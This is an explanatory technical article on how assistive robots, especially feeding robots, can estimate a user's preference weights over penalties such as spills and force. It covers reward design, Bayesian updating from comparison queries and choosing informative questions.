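# Estimating a user's preference weights while a robot learns by reinforcement

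## What does the robot not know about its user?

An assistive robot physically helps a person with everyday tasks such as eating, drinking, washing or dressing. There are usually many ways to do such a task, and people disagree about which are good. A preference weight is a number that records how much one person minds a particular fault, such as spilled food or a spoon that presses too hard on the lip. Researchers in this area want a robot to estimate these weights for each user while it is still learning the task itself by trial and error.

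A feeding robot, an arm beside a wheelchair with a spoon at its end, has two users. One hates spills and will tolerate a firm spoon. The other will tolerate crumbs on the shirt but not pressure on the mouth. Both want to be fed, but neither has told the robot about these preferences.

Real users differ in similar ways. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues list varying preferences among the reasons autonomous feeding is hard outside the laboratory in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) designed a mealtime robot after a study with 19 care recipients, then adapted it to two people and served each three meals in home trials. Asking people to describe what they want is of limited help because "slow" means different things to different people, as Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) point out in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*.

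Some weights may differ little between users. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on how robots can learn from human comparisons, reports a driving study in which users varied widely in how much they cared about the lane centre and the road's edge, but were very similar on speed and on avoiding collisions. There were exceptions: in another of the thesis's driving tasks, one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. If care tasks follow the same pattern, a designer could perhaps fix some weights for everybody and ask each user only about the rest.

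### Learning to feed anyone at all

A feeding robot first has to get food into its user's mouth. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trying actions and receiving scores for them. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) provides a simulated feeding task with all the standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment, including where the spoon is, how the arm bends, which way the head faces and where the bits of food are (small spheres in the simulator). The robot senses only the pose of its own hand, its joint angles, the forces at the hand and the pose of the user's head. An *action* is a small change to the arm's seven joint angles. Ten times per simulated second, the robot takes an action and the simulator computes the next state. The attempt ends after 200 steps, and its whole sequence of states and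 actions is a *trajectory*. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action, here a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

The *reward* is a number that the robot receives after every action. In the feeding task, the robot earns points for bringing the spoon closer to the mouth and for putting food in. It is trained to find a policy whose trajectories collect as many points as possible.

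Training then repeats three steps: the robot attempts the task, the simulator adds up the rewards, and an algorithm changes the network so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. At first the arm moves more or less at random. A common algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which clips the training objective so that changing the policy a lot in one update brings no benefit. Erickson and colleagues ran 36 simulations in parallel, updated the policy after each batch of 36 attempts, and stopped after 50,000 attempts. People would not let a robot practice this way on their mouths, which is one reason the training happens in simulation.

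Nothing in the loop checks whether the reward is the right one. The robot gets good at whatever the number counts.

### What the score leaves out

*Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) states the problem most directly. Its robot starts with only the *task reward*, which it gets for delivering the food. The simulated user judges the robot by the task reward minus penalties for how it did the task, each multiplied by that user's weight for it. The robot can measure spills and forces well enough, but it doesn't know the *weight vector* w, the list of all the user's weights.

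One simulated user in the study has a weight of 5 on high force and 1 on spilled food, while another has 0.005 on high force and 10 on spilled food. Relative to spills, force matters ten thousand times more to the first user than to the second. The researchers chose these numbers to make a strong contrast, and real users' weights probably differ less.

Qin and colleagues also measured the effect of this ignorance by comparing a robot trained with the user's full reward to one trained with only the task reward, averaging the results over four kinds of simulated user. Without the full reward, the success rate fell only from 100 to 98.8 per cent, but the spill penalty rose from 0.41 to 2.67 and the penalty for force in the wrong places rose from 0.76 to 1.42. A care home that counted only finished meals would therefore miss a difference that the person eating would notice.

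A robot could use one compromise set of weights for everyone, which is roughly what Erickson and colleagues did. Their simulator penalizes spills with a weight of 1 and high force with a weight of 0.05, whoever the user is. These weights are a reasonable default for comparing robots, but they describe our two users badly. A small invented example shows why an average would also describe them badly.

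Suppose the robot knows three ways to give a mouthful, and all three earn the full task reward of 50. The spill-averse user has a weight of 9 on each piece of spilled food and 1 on each unit of excess force. The force-averse user has weights of 1 and 9, in the same order. The average of the two users has a weight of 5 on each.

| Way of feeding | Pieces spilled | Excess force | Total for the spill-averse user | Total for the force-averse user | Total by average weights |
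|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 | 4 | 46 | 14 | 30 |
| Light | 4 | 0 | 14 | 46 | 30 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A robot with only the task reward scores every row 50, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. A robot with the average weights feeds everyone the middle way, so each user gets 40 when they could have had 46. This 6-point difference is the *regret*, which is how much a user loses, by their own true weights, because the robot acted on the wrong weights.

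That example is a favorable one because a decent compromise exists. If the middle way instead spilled 3 pieces and used 3 units of force, it would score 20 by any user's weights. The average weights would then rate firm and light equally, at 30. Whichever the robot chose, one of the two users would get 14 instead of 46 at every meal. The problem wouldn't show in the robot's own score, which uses the average weights that neither user has.

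### Working back from choices to weights

The robot needs evidence about the user's preference weights, w, but evidence from people is scarce and unreliable. When Shankar and colleagues asked 10 adults with paralysis to compare robot behaviours in pairs, the participants completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons within the 30-minute limit. A method therefore has to learn a lot from each answer and tolerate wrong ones. Most work in this area uses two pieces of mathematics to do this.

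One is a model of how people choose. Write $U_A$ for what trajectory A is worth to the user: its task reward minus its weighted penalties, as in the table. The *noisy-choice model* gives the probability that the user picks A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-b\,(U_A-U_B))}$$

Here b measures how consistently the user picks the better option. The user chooses at random when b is 0 and almost always picks the better option when b is very large. In between, mistakes are more likely when the options' totals are closer. With b at 0.1, the spill-averse user picks the firm way (46) over the middle way (40) 65 per cent of the time, and picks the firm way over the light way, a gap of 32 points, 96 per cent of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so when both trajectories earn the same task reward, that reward cancels out and the user's answer is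 evidence about the penalties alone.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the formula to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons and liken it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Under the original formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button. They therefore modified it by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of a wrong answer even when the right one is obvious.

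Shankar and colleagues doubt that people are this orderly. In their example, a user prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. This is a fair objection to any score that weights each fault separately and adds up the results. It is a weaker objection to the choice formula itself, since a designer who anticipated the problem could add a penalty for being both fast and silent and keep the rest.

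The other piece is Bayes' rule, which turns choices back into weights:

$$P(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\;P(w)$$

On the right, P(w) is how plausible a weight vector was before the user's answer, and P(answer | w) comes from the noisy-choice model. The left side is the *posterior*, the robot's distribution over weight vectors after the answer. The sign in the middle means "proportional to". The robot multiplies the two terms on the right for every candidate weight vector, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

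Suppose the robot considers only two candidates, spill-averse (9, 1) and force-averse (1, 9), at 50 per cent each, with b at 0.1. It shows the user the firm way and the original middle way from the table, and the user picks firm. A spill-averse person would do that 65 per cent of the time and a force-averse person only 7 per cent, so the probability of "spill-averse" rises to 90 per cent. If the user had picked the middle way, it would have dropped only to 28 per cent, because spill-averse people choose the middle way fairly often too. How much the robot learns from a question therefore depends on the reply. If the robot then asks a second question, firm against light, and the user again picks firm, the probability passes 99 per cent. It never reaches 100 per cent, so later answers can still correct for a mistaken one.

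With more penalties, and weights that can take any value, a program can't list every candidate, so it typically works with a large random sample of them. The rule stays the same, and it also accepts other kinds of evidence, provided someone can write down how likely that evidence would be under each weight vector. Bıyık, for instance, uses demonstrations to set the starting distribution and comparisons to sharpen it. The usual calculation also assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the user's weights, not on earlier questions. I doubt this holds for someone who is tired thirty minutes into a session.

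### Estimating, training, or both

The phrase "learning a user's preferences" refers to three different tasks, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

*Estimating the weights* ends with only a posterior over the preference weights w, and the robot does not yet move the spoon any differently. Bıyık's thesis separates learning a model of a person from adapting to that person, and concentrates on learning the model.

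*Obtaining a policy for given weights* comes after estimation. Given weights w, training finds behaviour that scores well by them. Erickson and colleagues did this with their one fixed vector. A training run took 2 to 19 hours depending on the task, or about six days for dressing, where the simulator has to handle cloth. Even a robot with a perfect estimate of its user's weights could not help right away if it first had to train for hours.

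*Doing both at once* means that the estimate changes while the policy trains on it. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the policy trained on a predicted reward while people compared short clips of its behaviour, and the program kept refitting the prediction to their answers. Qin and colleagues also estimate during training, but from the interaction itself, without asking anything. Combining the two is difficult because estimation and training depend on each other. Until the arm can hold a spoon level, its trajectories probably carry little information about how anyone likes to be fed. The policy also has to learn from a changing reward, and Christiano and colleagues picked their training algorithms partly for their ability to handle this.

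### Where the approach comes from

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as finding the reward function behind behaviour that is already optimal. They found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem that still affects weight estimates. The approach also needs someone to demonstrate optimal behaviour to the robot, which is hard for a person who cannot lift a spoon. In 2017 two groups used comparisons instead. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had people compare pairs of driving trajectories, with software choosing each pair to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari players and simulated robots from comparisons of clips lasting one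 or two seconds, using between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. In 2019 Erickson and colleagues introduced the care tasks in a simulator, with penalties for discomfort in the reward and the same weights for every simulated person. In 2024 Qin and colleagues used that simulator but gave its simulated users different weights and hid the weights from the robot.

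## How are a user's priorities written into a reward?

At every time step, the simulator that Erickson and colleagues built scores the robot on how well the task is going and on how much the person would mind the way the robot is doing it. The second score is a weighted sum of seven penalties:

$$r_{\text{pref}}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} a_i\, w_i\, C_i(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $C_i(s)$ is the size of penalty $i$ in that state, and $w_i$ is the preference weight on that penalty. Each $a_i$ turns penalty $i$ on (1) or off (0) for a given task. For example, feeding involves no garment, so the garment penalty can stay off.

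| Penalty | Default weight | Amount that costs as much as one unit of spilling |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 | 4 |
| Force away from the target (in feeding, anywhere but the mouth) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Force above 10 newtons (N) near the target | 0.05 | 20 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 | 1 |
| Force of a garment on the body | 0.01 | 100 |
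| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 | 100 |

The last column divides the weight on spilling by each of the other weights. By default, the ratio for high force is 20, so one unit of spilling is as bad as 20 units of high force. Pressure has its own entry because a robot that lifts someone's arm sometimes has to push hard, which is acceptable if the force is spread over a large area.

The weights stay the same throughout an attempt, so a whole trajectory is worth

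$$U = R_{\text{task}} - \sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the total task reward and $\Phi_i$ is the penalty total, meaning penalty i summed over all the time steps. Only the totals count. A single jab and a light touch that lasts ten seconds cost the same if they add up to the same force. The 10 N cut-off partly repairs this, since a light touch near the mouth never reaches it.

Erickson and colleagues chose the default weights themselves, introducing them with "For our environments, we use" and offering no survey, measurement or argument to support them. The 10 N limit has a little more support, since *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) cites an earlier study for it, *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Erickson, Clever and colleagues, 2017), in which a robot pulled a hospital gown onto the arms of 10 people. Even if 10 N is a suitable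 limit for dressing someone's arm, it may be too much when a spoon presses on their lip.

*Assistive VR Gym* also had people try policies trained with these rewards. After pilot tests in virtual reality, the researchers retrained the robots on simulated bodies with varied torso heights and waist angles, without changing the preference weights. Eight able-bodied adults aged 19 to 24 then tried the old and new policies and rated the new ones significantly higher for comfort and safety. Much of the earlier discomfort therefore came from robots that were bad at the task, and better weights would not have fixed it. The study didn't test whether the weights suited the participants.

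Later researchers have reused the defaults. *PrefCLM* (2024), for instance, used them to pre-train a feeding robot before a study with real users.

### Five settings and one reversal

Qin and colleagues kept three of the penalties for their feeding experiments and varied the weights. Setting 0 uses the default weights, and Settings 1 to 4 represent the four simulated users.

| Setting | Force away from the mouth | High force | Spilled food | High force that costs as much as one spill |
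|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (defaults) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 (minds high force and spills) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 (minds force most) | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 (minds little) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 4 (minds spills most) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 10 | 2,000 |

Two invented trajectories, A and B, earn the same task reward. In A, force away from the mouth adds up to 2, there is no high force, and one piece of food lands on the user. In B, force away from the mouth also adds up to 2, high force adds up to 3, and nothing spills.

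| | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 2 | 0.10 × 2 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.2 | 0.10 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 15.2 | A |
| Setting 4 | 0.10 × 2 + 0.005 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10.2 | 0.10 × 2 + 0.005 × 3 + 10 × 0 = 0.215 | B |

The two rows have the same robot movements and measurements but different weights, which reverse the ranking. A robot that has learned to produce B serves the spill-averse user almost perfectly but loses the force-averse user 14 points at every attempt.

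Settings 0, 1 and 3 rank the two trajectories the same way as Setting 4. A is better only for a user who minds 3 units of high force more than one spill, and Setting 2 is the only setting where one spill counts for less than 3 units of high force. Settings 0, 1 and 3 have exactly the same exchange rate between spills and high force, so the four simulated users have only three different rates, even though the weights in the table differ by factors of up to a thousand.

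Qin and colleagues describe Setting 4 as suited to users who are insensitive to force, which only partly fits its weights. Its weight on high force is tiny, but its weight on force away from the mouth is ten times the default, the same as in Setting 2, which represents a force-averse user.

### A weight needs a unit

Each default weight is a number of points per unit of something, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the unit. If a programmer switched the high-force penalty from newtons to kilonewtons, the weight of 0.05 would have to become 50 to describe the same user. The order of the default weights, with spills at the top and pressure at the bottom, is therefore not a ranking of the user's priorities.

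How often the robot receives a penalty also matters. Suppose the hand of a one-armed robot moves at a steady 5 centimetres per second for a full 20-second attempt, which is 200 time steps. Erickson and colleagues' formula counts a one-armed robot's hand speed twice, once as the left hand and once as the right. If the simulator measures speed in metres per second, the speed penalty is 0.25 × 0.1 × 200, or 5 points. That equals the penalty for five units of spilling, although the weight on speed is only a quarter as large. Running the simulator at 20 steps per second instead of 10, with the same weights, would double the penalty for moving but not the penalty for a spill that the simulator counts once.

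*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulated human arms trained to use computer interfaces. In a tracking task, smaller bonus weights worked better, and the researchers suspect this was because the simulated person could collect the bonus many times in one trial.

A term with a small weight can still have a large effect on the reward. In the arm-lifting task in Erickson and colleagues' simulator, pressure has a weight of 0.01, but the robots often lifted the arm with the thin edge of the tool, and the resulting pressure took away a large part of their reward. All four robots averaged between −162 and −228 points, and the best of them succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts.

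One remedy is to express everything in a unit people already understand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose using money as the unit for self-driving cars. Few people could put a price on pressure against the lip, but many could probably say how many crumbs on the shirt would be just as bad. The last column of the first table is in roughly that unit.

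### The overall size of the weights

Each weight in Setting 3 is one-tenth of the corresponding weight in Setting 0. If two trajectories earn the same task reward, both settings rank them the same way, because dividing every penalty by ten does not change their order. The rankings can differ when the task rewards differ. Suppose the robot could earn 5 more points of task reward by working faster, but would spill 10 more pieces of food. Working faster would lower the total reward under Setting 0, which subtracts 10 points for the extra spills, but raise it under Setting 3, which subtracts 1. The ratios between the weights show which faults a user minds most, while their overall size shows how much successful feeding the user would give up to avoid faults.

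This also limits what a robot can learn from choices. In the noisy-choice model, the user's consistency b multiplies the difference in value between the options. If the options have equal task rewards, a user with Setting 0 and a b of 1 gives the same pattern of answers as a user with Setting 3 and a b of 10. The robot can't tell strong preferences held by an erratic person from mild preferences held by a consistent one. To separate them, it has to show options with different task rewards or learn b from another source.

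Weights that are too large can stop the robot from learning anything. Early in training, when every approach to the user ends badly, staying away may be the best policy the robot has found, because it avoids spilling anything or pressing on the user. In *Demystifying Reward Design*, changing the weight on distance to the target a thousandfold had hardly any effect when there was no penalty for effort. When there was one, weighting it too heavily made the simulated person fail the task, and the range of weights that worked depended on how the researchers measured effort.

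Designers can limit penalties in several ways. *Assistax* (2025), a newer set of simulated care tasks, scales its penalties to a fixed budget of 40 to 50 per cent of the highest reward available per step. Qin and colleagues adjust the estimated penalties according to the robot's latest success rate, so that the task comes first. For collisions, Knox and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a small weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They insist that the weight reach its true value because how much a person minds a collision does not depend on how well the car currently drives.

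### Checking what the numbers imply

Most designers set weights by trial and error. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) observes that many practical robot rewards are weighted sums and that no systematic procedure exists for tuning the weights. Knox and colleagues asked researchers in autonomous driving how they had designed their rewards. All eight groups that answered had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably.

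*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy with it and uses the results to revise the reward. Most of the rewards were still weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjusted the coefficients.

Tuning a reward until the behaviour looks right can miss faults that are not visible. In the same study, a robot trained to scratch an itch in Assistax earned at least 75 per cent of the available task reward but scored badly on the user's preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 N, which is 300 times the limit in Erickson and colleagues' simulator. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the robots and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores on ordinary tabletop tasks (0.78) but poorly on the care tasks (0.36),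 where success depends on quantities such as contact force that a video does not show.

Knox and colleagues recommend checking the weights before training. The simplest check is whether the reward ranks two outcomes the same way everybody does. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine published rewards for which they could calculate this, seven gave the crash a higher score.

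A finer check uses gambles. Take a bad outcome, a safe one and a good one, worth $G_{\text{bad}}$, $G_{\text{safe}}$ and $G_{\text{good}}$, and find the probability p at which the safe outcome is worth exactly as much as the gamble:

$$G_{\text{safe}} = p\,G_{\text{good}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{bad}}$$

For the driving rewards, p gives the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. In all nine rewards, that rate was at least 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

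The same test works on a feeding robot. Suppose a mouthful earns 50 points, skipping it earns 0, and a clumsy delivery gets the food in but applies 40 units of high force. The default weights subtract 2 points for that force, so a clumsy delivery is still worth 48, and the robot should never skip a mouthful, however likely it is to hurt someone. Setting 2 subtracts 200 points, which makes a clumsy delivery worth −150. Attempting a delivery then breaks even when the probability of a clean one is p = 0.75, so the robot should go ahead whenever the chance of hurting the user is below one in four. Few force-averse people would agree to that. A user could reject this gamble without knowing what a weight is, and the designer would then know that even a weight of 5 is too low.

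Knox and colleagues also warn that leaving an outcome out of the reward amounts to assuming that nobody minds it. *PrefCLM* lists hand speed and fast-moving food among the penalties for feeding. Qin and colleagues' three penalties include neither, so all of their simulated users are indifferent to how fast the spoon approaches.

### Compromises that no weights select

Some preferences do not fit a weighted sum, even with well-chosen units and sizes. The table shows the firm and light ways of feeding from the earlier example, along with the clumsier version of the middle way. It lists only their penalties because all three earn the same task reward.

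| Way of feeding | Pieces spilled | Excess force | Cost at weights (9, 1) | Cost at weights (5, 5) | Cost at weights (1, 9) | Larger of the two faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Light | 4 | 0 | 36 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |

None of these ways is worse than another on both spills and force. Going from middle to firm saves three spills but adds a unit of force, and going from middle to light does the opposite. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every count. A fourth way with 5 spills and 5 units of force would not be on it, because the middle way beats it on both.

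The middle way is on the front, but it never wins at any of the weights in the table, and no other weights would help. Call the weights x for spills and y for force. Firm costs 4y and light costs 4x, so the average of the two is 2x + 2y, and the cheaper of them costs at most that. The middle way costs 3x + 3y, which is always more. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, define the *convex coverage set* as the part of the front that weights can reach:

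$$\text{CCS} = \{\,v \in F \;:\; \text{for some } w,\;\; w \cdot v \ge w \cdot v' \;\text{ for all } v' \in F\,\}$$

F is the Pareto front, and v lists an option's results, with faults counted as negative numbers so that higher is better. The firm and light options are in the convex coverage set, but the middle way is not. The original middle way, with 1 spill and 1 unit of force, is in the set, and it is the best option for every user whose two weights differ by less than a factor of three.

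A robot that alternated between firm and light would average 2 spills and 2 units of force per mouthful, which is better than the middle way's 3 and 3. A weighted sum therefore works well for a user who cares about the average over a meal. But some people care about each mouthful. Someone who doesn't mind three crumbs but has to change their shirt after four, and whose lip hurts at 4 units of force but not at 3, would want the middle way every time, and no estimate of their weights, however accurate, would make the robot choose it.

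### Other ways to write priorities

**Strict priority orders.** A *lexicographic* order ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words. If force comes first, the option with less force wins, and spills matter only when the forces are equal. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, cite half a dozen studies as evidence that people make decisions this way, and they point out that no single reward function can represent a strict order over two quantities that vary continuously. But a weighted sum can represent one if the quantities come in whole units and have a maximum. Suppose a spoon holds eight pieces of food and force is measured in whole units. With a weight of 1 on spills and 9 on force, the force-averse user would rather lose the whole spoonful than feel one more unit of force, so force has strict priority.

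A strict order permits no trade at all. A user who put force first would refuse a clean meal to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more pressure, so the gamble test has no break-even point. Hüyük and colleagues soften the order by ignoring small differences. In their model, the probability that A is noticeably better than B on criterion i is

$$P(A \succ_i B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b_i\,(r_i(A)-r_i(B)-t_i)\big)}$$

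where $r_i$ is the reward for criterion i, $b_i$ is the user's consistency and $t_i$ is the tolerance. The user moves to the next criterion only if neither option is noticeably better on the current one. With a single criterion and a tolerance of zero, this is the noisy-choice model again.

Tolerance for small differences can make a user's preferences run in a circle. Suppose a user cares first about low force and then about few spills, but ignores force differences of up to 2 units. Option P has 0 force and 4 spills, Q has 2 force and 2 spills, and R has 4 force and no spills. The user prefers Q to P, because they ignore the 2-unit difference in force and Q spills less. They prefer R to Q for the same reason. But they prefer P to R, because a difference of 4 units is too big to ignore. A robot therefore cannot find this user's favourite, since the user prefers another option to each of the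 three. Hüyük and colleagues treat such circles as something a single reward cannot capture. Real people may well have circular preferences, but a standard learning algorithm needs one number to maximize.

**Thresholds.** A designer can also set a limit on a fault and let the robot do the task as well as it can within that limit. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) does this for dressing, requiring the force of the garment on the person to stay below a fixed limit at every time step. This catches a single jab that a total would hide. The limit is also in newtons, so a user or a nurse can discuss it without understanding the task reward. *Constraints as Rewards* goes further and replaces weighted terms with constraints to avoid tuning the weights, but someone still has to choose the limits. The robot also has no reason to be gentler once it is below the limit, so 9 N is as good as 1 N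 if both are allowed. If the robot can't do the task within the limit, the method doesn't indicate how far to relax it. Hüyük and colleagues classify constraints as a special case of a strict order, with the limits first and the task second.

**Nonlinear utilities.** The most general option is to let the value of a trajectory be any function of its penalty totals. Yang and colleagues mention two functions that other researchers have tried, the score on the worst objective and the number of objectives that pass a threshold. Either could select the clumsier middle way from the table. The drawback is that a fault no longer lowers the value by a fixed amount. For a person who changes their shirt after four crumbs, the fourth is far worse than the third, so the robot has to count what it has already spilled to know how bad the next spill would be. Yang and colleagues add that methods that use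 these functions find a policy for one known preference, so they fail when the preference is unknown. The robot also has more to estimate, from people who may answer only about 40 questions in a session.

A simpler fix is to keep the sum and put a cut-off inside one of the penalties. A designer could add a penalty that equals 1 when more than three pieces land on the user and 0 otherwise, and give it a weight like any other. The mathematics for estimating the weights stays the same. The 10 N cut-off in Erickson and colleagues' simulator already works this way. The drawback is that the designer has to guess the cut-off, because the robot learns only the weight. No weight on force above 10 N can describe a user whose limit is 6 N.

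## How can a robot learn the weights by asking?

Once a designer has chosen the penalties, the robot can estimate a user's weights with *comparison queries*. In each query, the robot shows the user two or more trajectories and asks which is better, so the user never has to rate how bad a spill is with a number.

### From an answer to a new posterior

Suppose the feeding robot shows its user two ways of giving a mouthful, A and B, which earn the same task reward. In A, nothing spills and the excess force adds up to 3. In B, one piece of food lands on the user and the excess force adds up to 2. The robot first subtracts one set of penalty totals from the other:

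$$\psi = \Phi_B - \Phi_A = (1, -1)$$

B has one more spill and one less unit of force. Because the task rewards cancel out, A's advantage for a user with weights w is

$$U_A - U_B = w \cdot \psi = w_{\text{spill}} - w_{\text{force}}$$

The robot considers three candidate weight vectors, gives each a probability of one-third, and assumes a consistency b of 1. The user answers "A", and later answers "A" again to the same question.

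| Candidate (spill, force) | A's advantage | Chance of answering "A" | Posterior after one "A" | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The third column comes from the noisy-choice model. The fourth comes from Bayes' rule and becomes the prior for the next answer. If the second answer had been "B", the posterior would have been 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31, because someone who minds both faults equally is the most likely to give contradictory answers.

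Repeating a question is a poor way to gather evidence from a real person, who may just remember their earlier answer. The calculation would still count the second answer as new evidence.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, sample candidate weights with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which visits weights more often where the posterior is higher. To speed this up, they replace the logistic function with a simpler one that equals 1 whenever the candidate agrees with the answer or is indifferent. In the example, one answer of "A" would then give the three candidates probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. This still lowers the probability of the candidate that disagrees with the answer, but it no longer separates the other two.

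### Each answer cuts the space of weights

The geometry is easiest to see with a user who never makes mistakes. If this user answers "A", w · ψ must be positive. The weight vectors for which w · ψ is zero form a flat boundary through the origin, at right angles to ψ. With two weights the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane. The answer rules out every weight vector on the side where w · ψ is negative.

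Each boundary corresponds to an exchange rate between faults. The earlier example had three ways of feeding: firm (no spills, 4 units of force), light (4 spills, no force) and the original middle way (1 of each). A user picks firm over light if a spill is worse than one unit of force. They pick firm over middle only if a spill is worse than three units of force, and light over middle only if a unit of force is worse than three spills. These three comparisons divide the possible weights into four wedges. Someone who prefers middle to firm and firm to light minds a spill between one and three times as much as a unit of force. To narrow that range, the robot would have to show them a new trade, such as one spill against two units of force.

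Because every boundary passes through the origin, perfect answers reveal the direction of the weight vector but not its length. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore require its length to be at most 1.

A hard cut is risky with real people, because one mistaken answer would permanently eliminate the user's true weights. The noisy-choice model lowers the probability of candidates that conflict with the answer without removing them, and lowers it most for those far from the boundary. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use a cruder rule in their experiments. They multiply each candidate's probability by 0.85 if it agrees with the answer and by 0.15 if it doesn't, however close it is to the boundary.

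### Choosing the next question

A comparison of two trajectories provides at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, so a robot that can ask only about 40 questions should choose them carefully.

**Volume removal.** Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing the question that removes the most "volume", meaning the total of the posterior before the robot rescales it. Bıyık and Sadigh write the rule as

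$$\max_{A,B}\; \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A \mid w)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B \mid w)] \,\big\}$$

where the averages run over the robot's current posterior. The minimum protects against an unhelpful reply, since even the answer that removes less volume should remove a lot. The score can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when the robot thinks both answers equally likely.

A pointless question also scores 0.5. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that showing the user the same trajectory twice is an optimal question by this rule. The user has to guess, so every candidate loses half its probability, and rescaling then restores the original probabilities.

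**Information gain.** Their alternative subtracts the user's uncertainty from the robot's:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

H is entropy, which is 1 bit when two replies are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the reply, and the second measures how unsure the user would be on average. A good question has an answer that the robot can't easily predict but the user can easily give. The table scores three possible questions, using the three candidates from before with equal probabilities.

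| Question | A's advantage under each candidate | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| One spill against one unit of force | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.11 bits |
| Eight spills against eight units of force | 8, 0, −8 | 0.5 | 0.66 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, but information gain is highest for the last one, because anyone who minds one fault more than the other will almost certainly answer it correctly.

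Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, with 100 runs each, and the robot learned faster with information gain on all of them. They also asked people 30 questions each, half from each rule, in random order. Fifteen people answered for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three cases. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. One drawback, which Bıyık and colleagues take from later research, is that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned.

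Letting the user answer "about equal" helps too. The robot then needs a probability for that answer, which Bıyık and colleagues get from a threshold δ, the smallest difference the user notices:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta + U_B - U_A)}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With δ at 1, a user who is exactly indifferent says "about equal" 46 per cent of the time. Offering "about equal" as an answer reduced wrong answers under both rules and stopped the identical pair from being an optimal question for volume removal.

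**Maximum regret.** Wilde and colleagues object that users care about what the robot does, whatever weights it uses internally. Many different weight vectors lead to the same best behaviour, so a robot can waste questions telling them apart. Their method considers pairs of candidates, $w_P$ and $w_Q$, and finds the best path for each, P and Q. It then calculates how bad P would be if $w_Q$ were true:

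$$r(w_P, w_Q) = \frac{\text{cost of } P \text{ under } w_Q}{\text{lowest possible cost under } w_Q}$$

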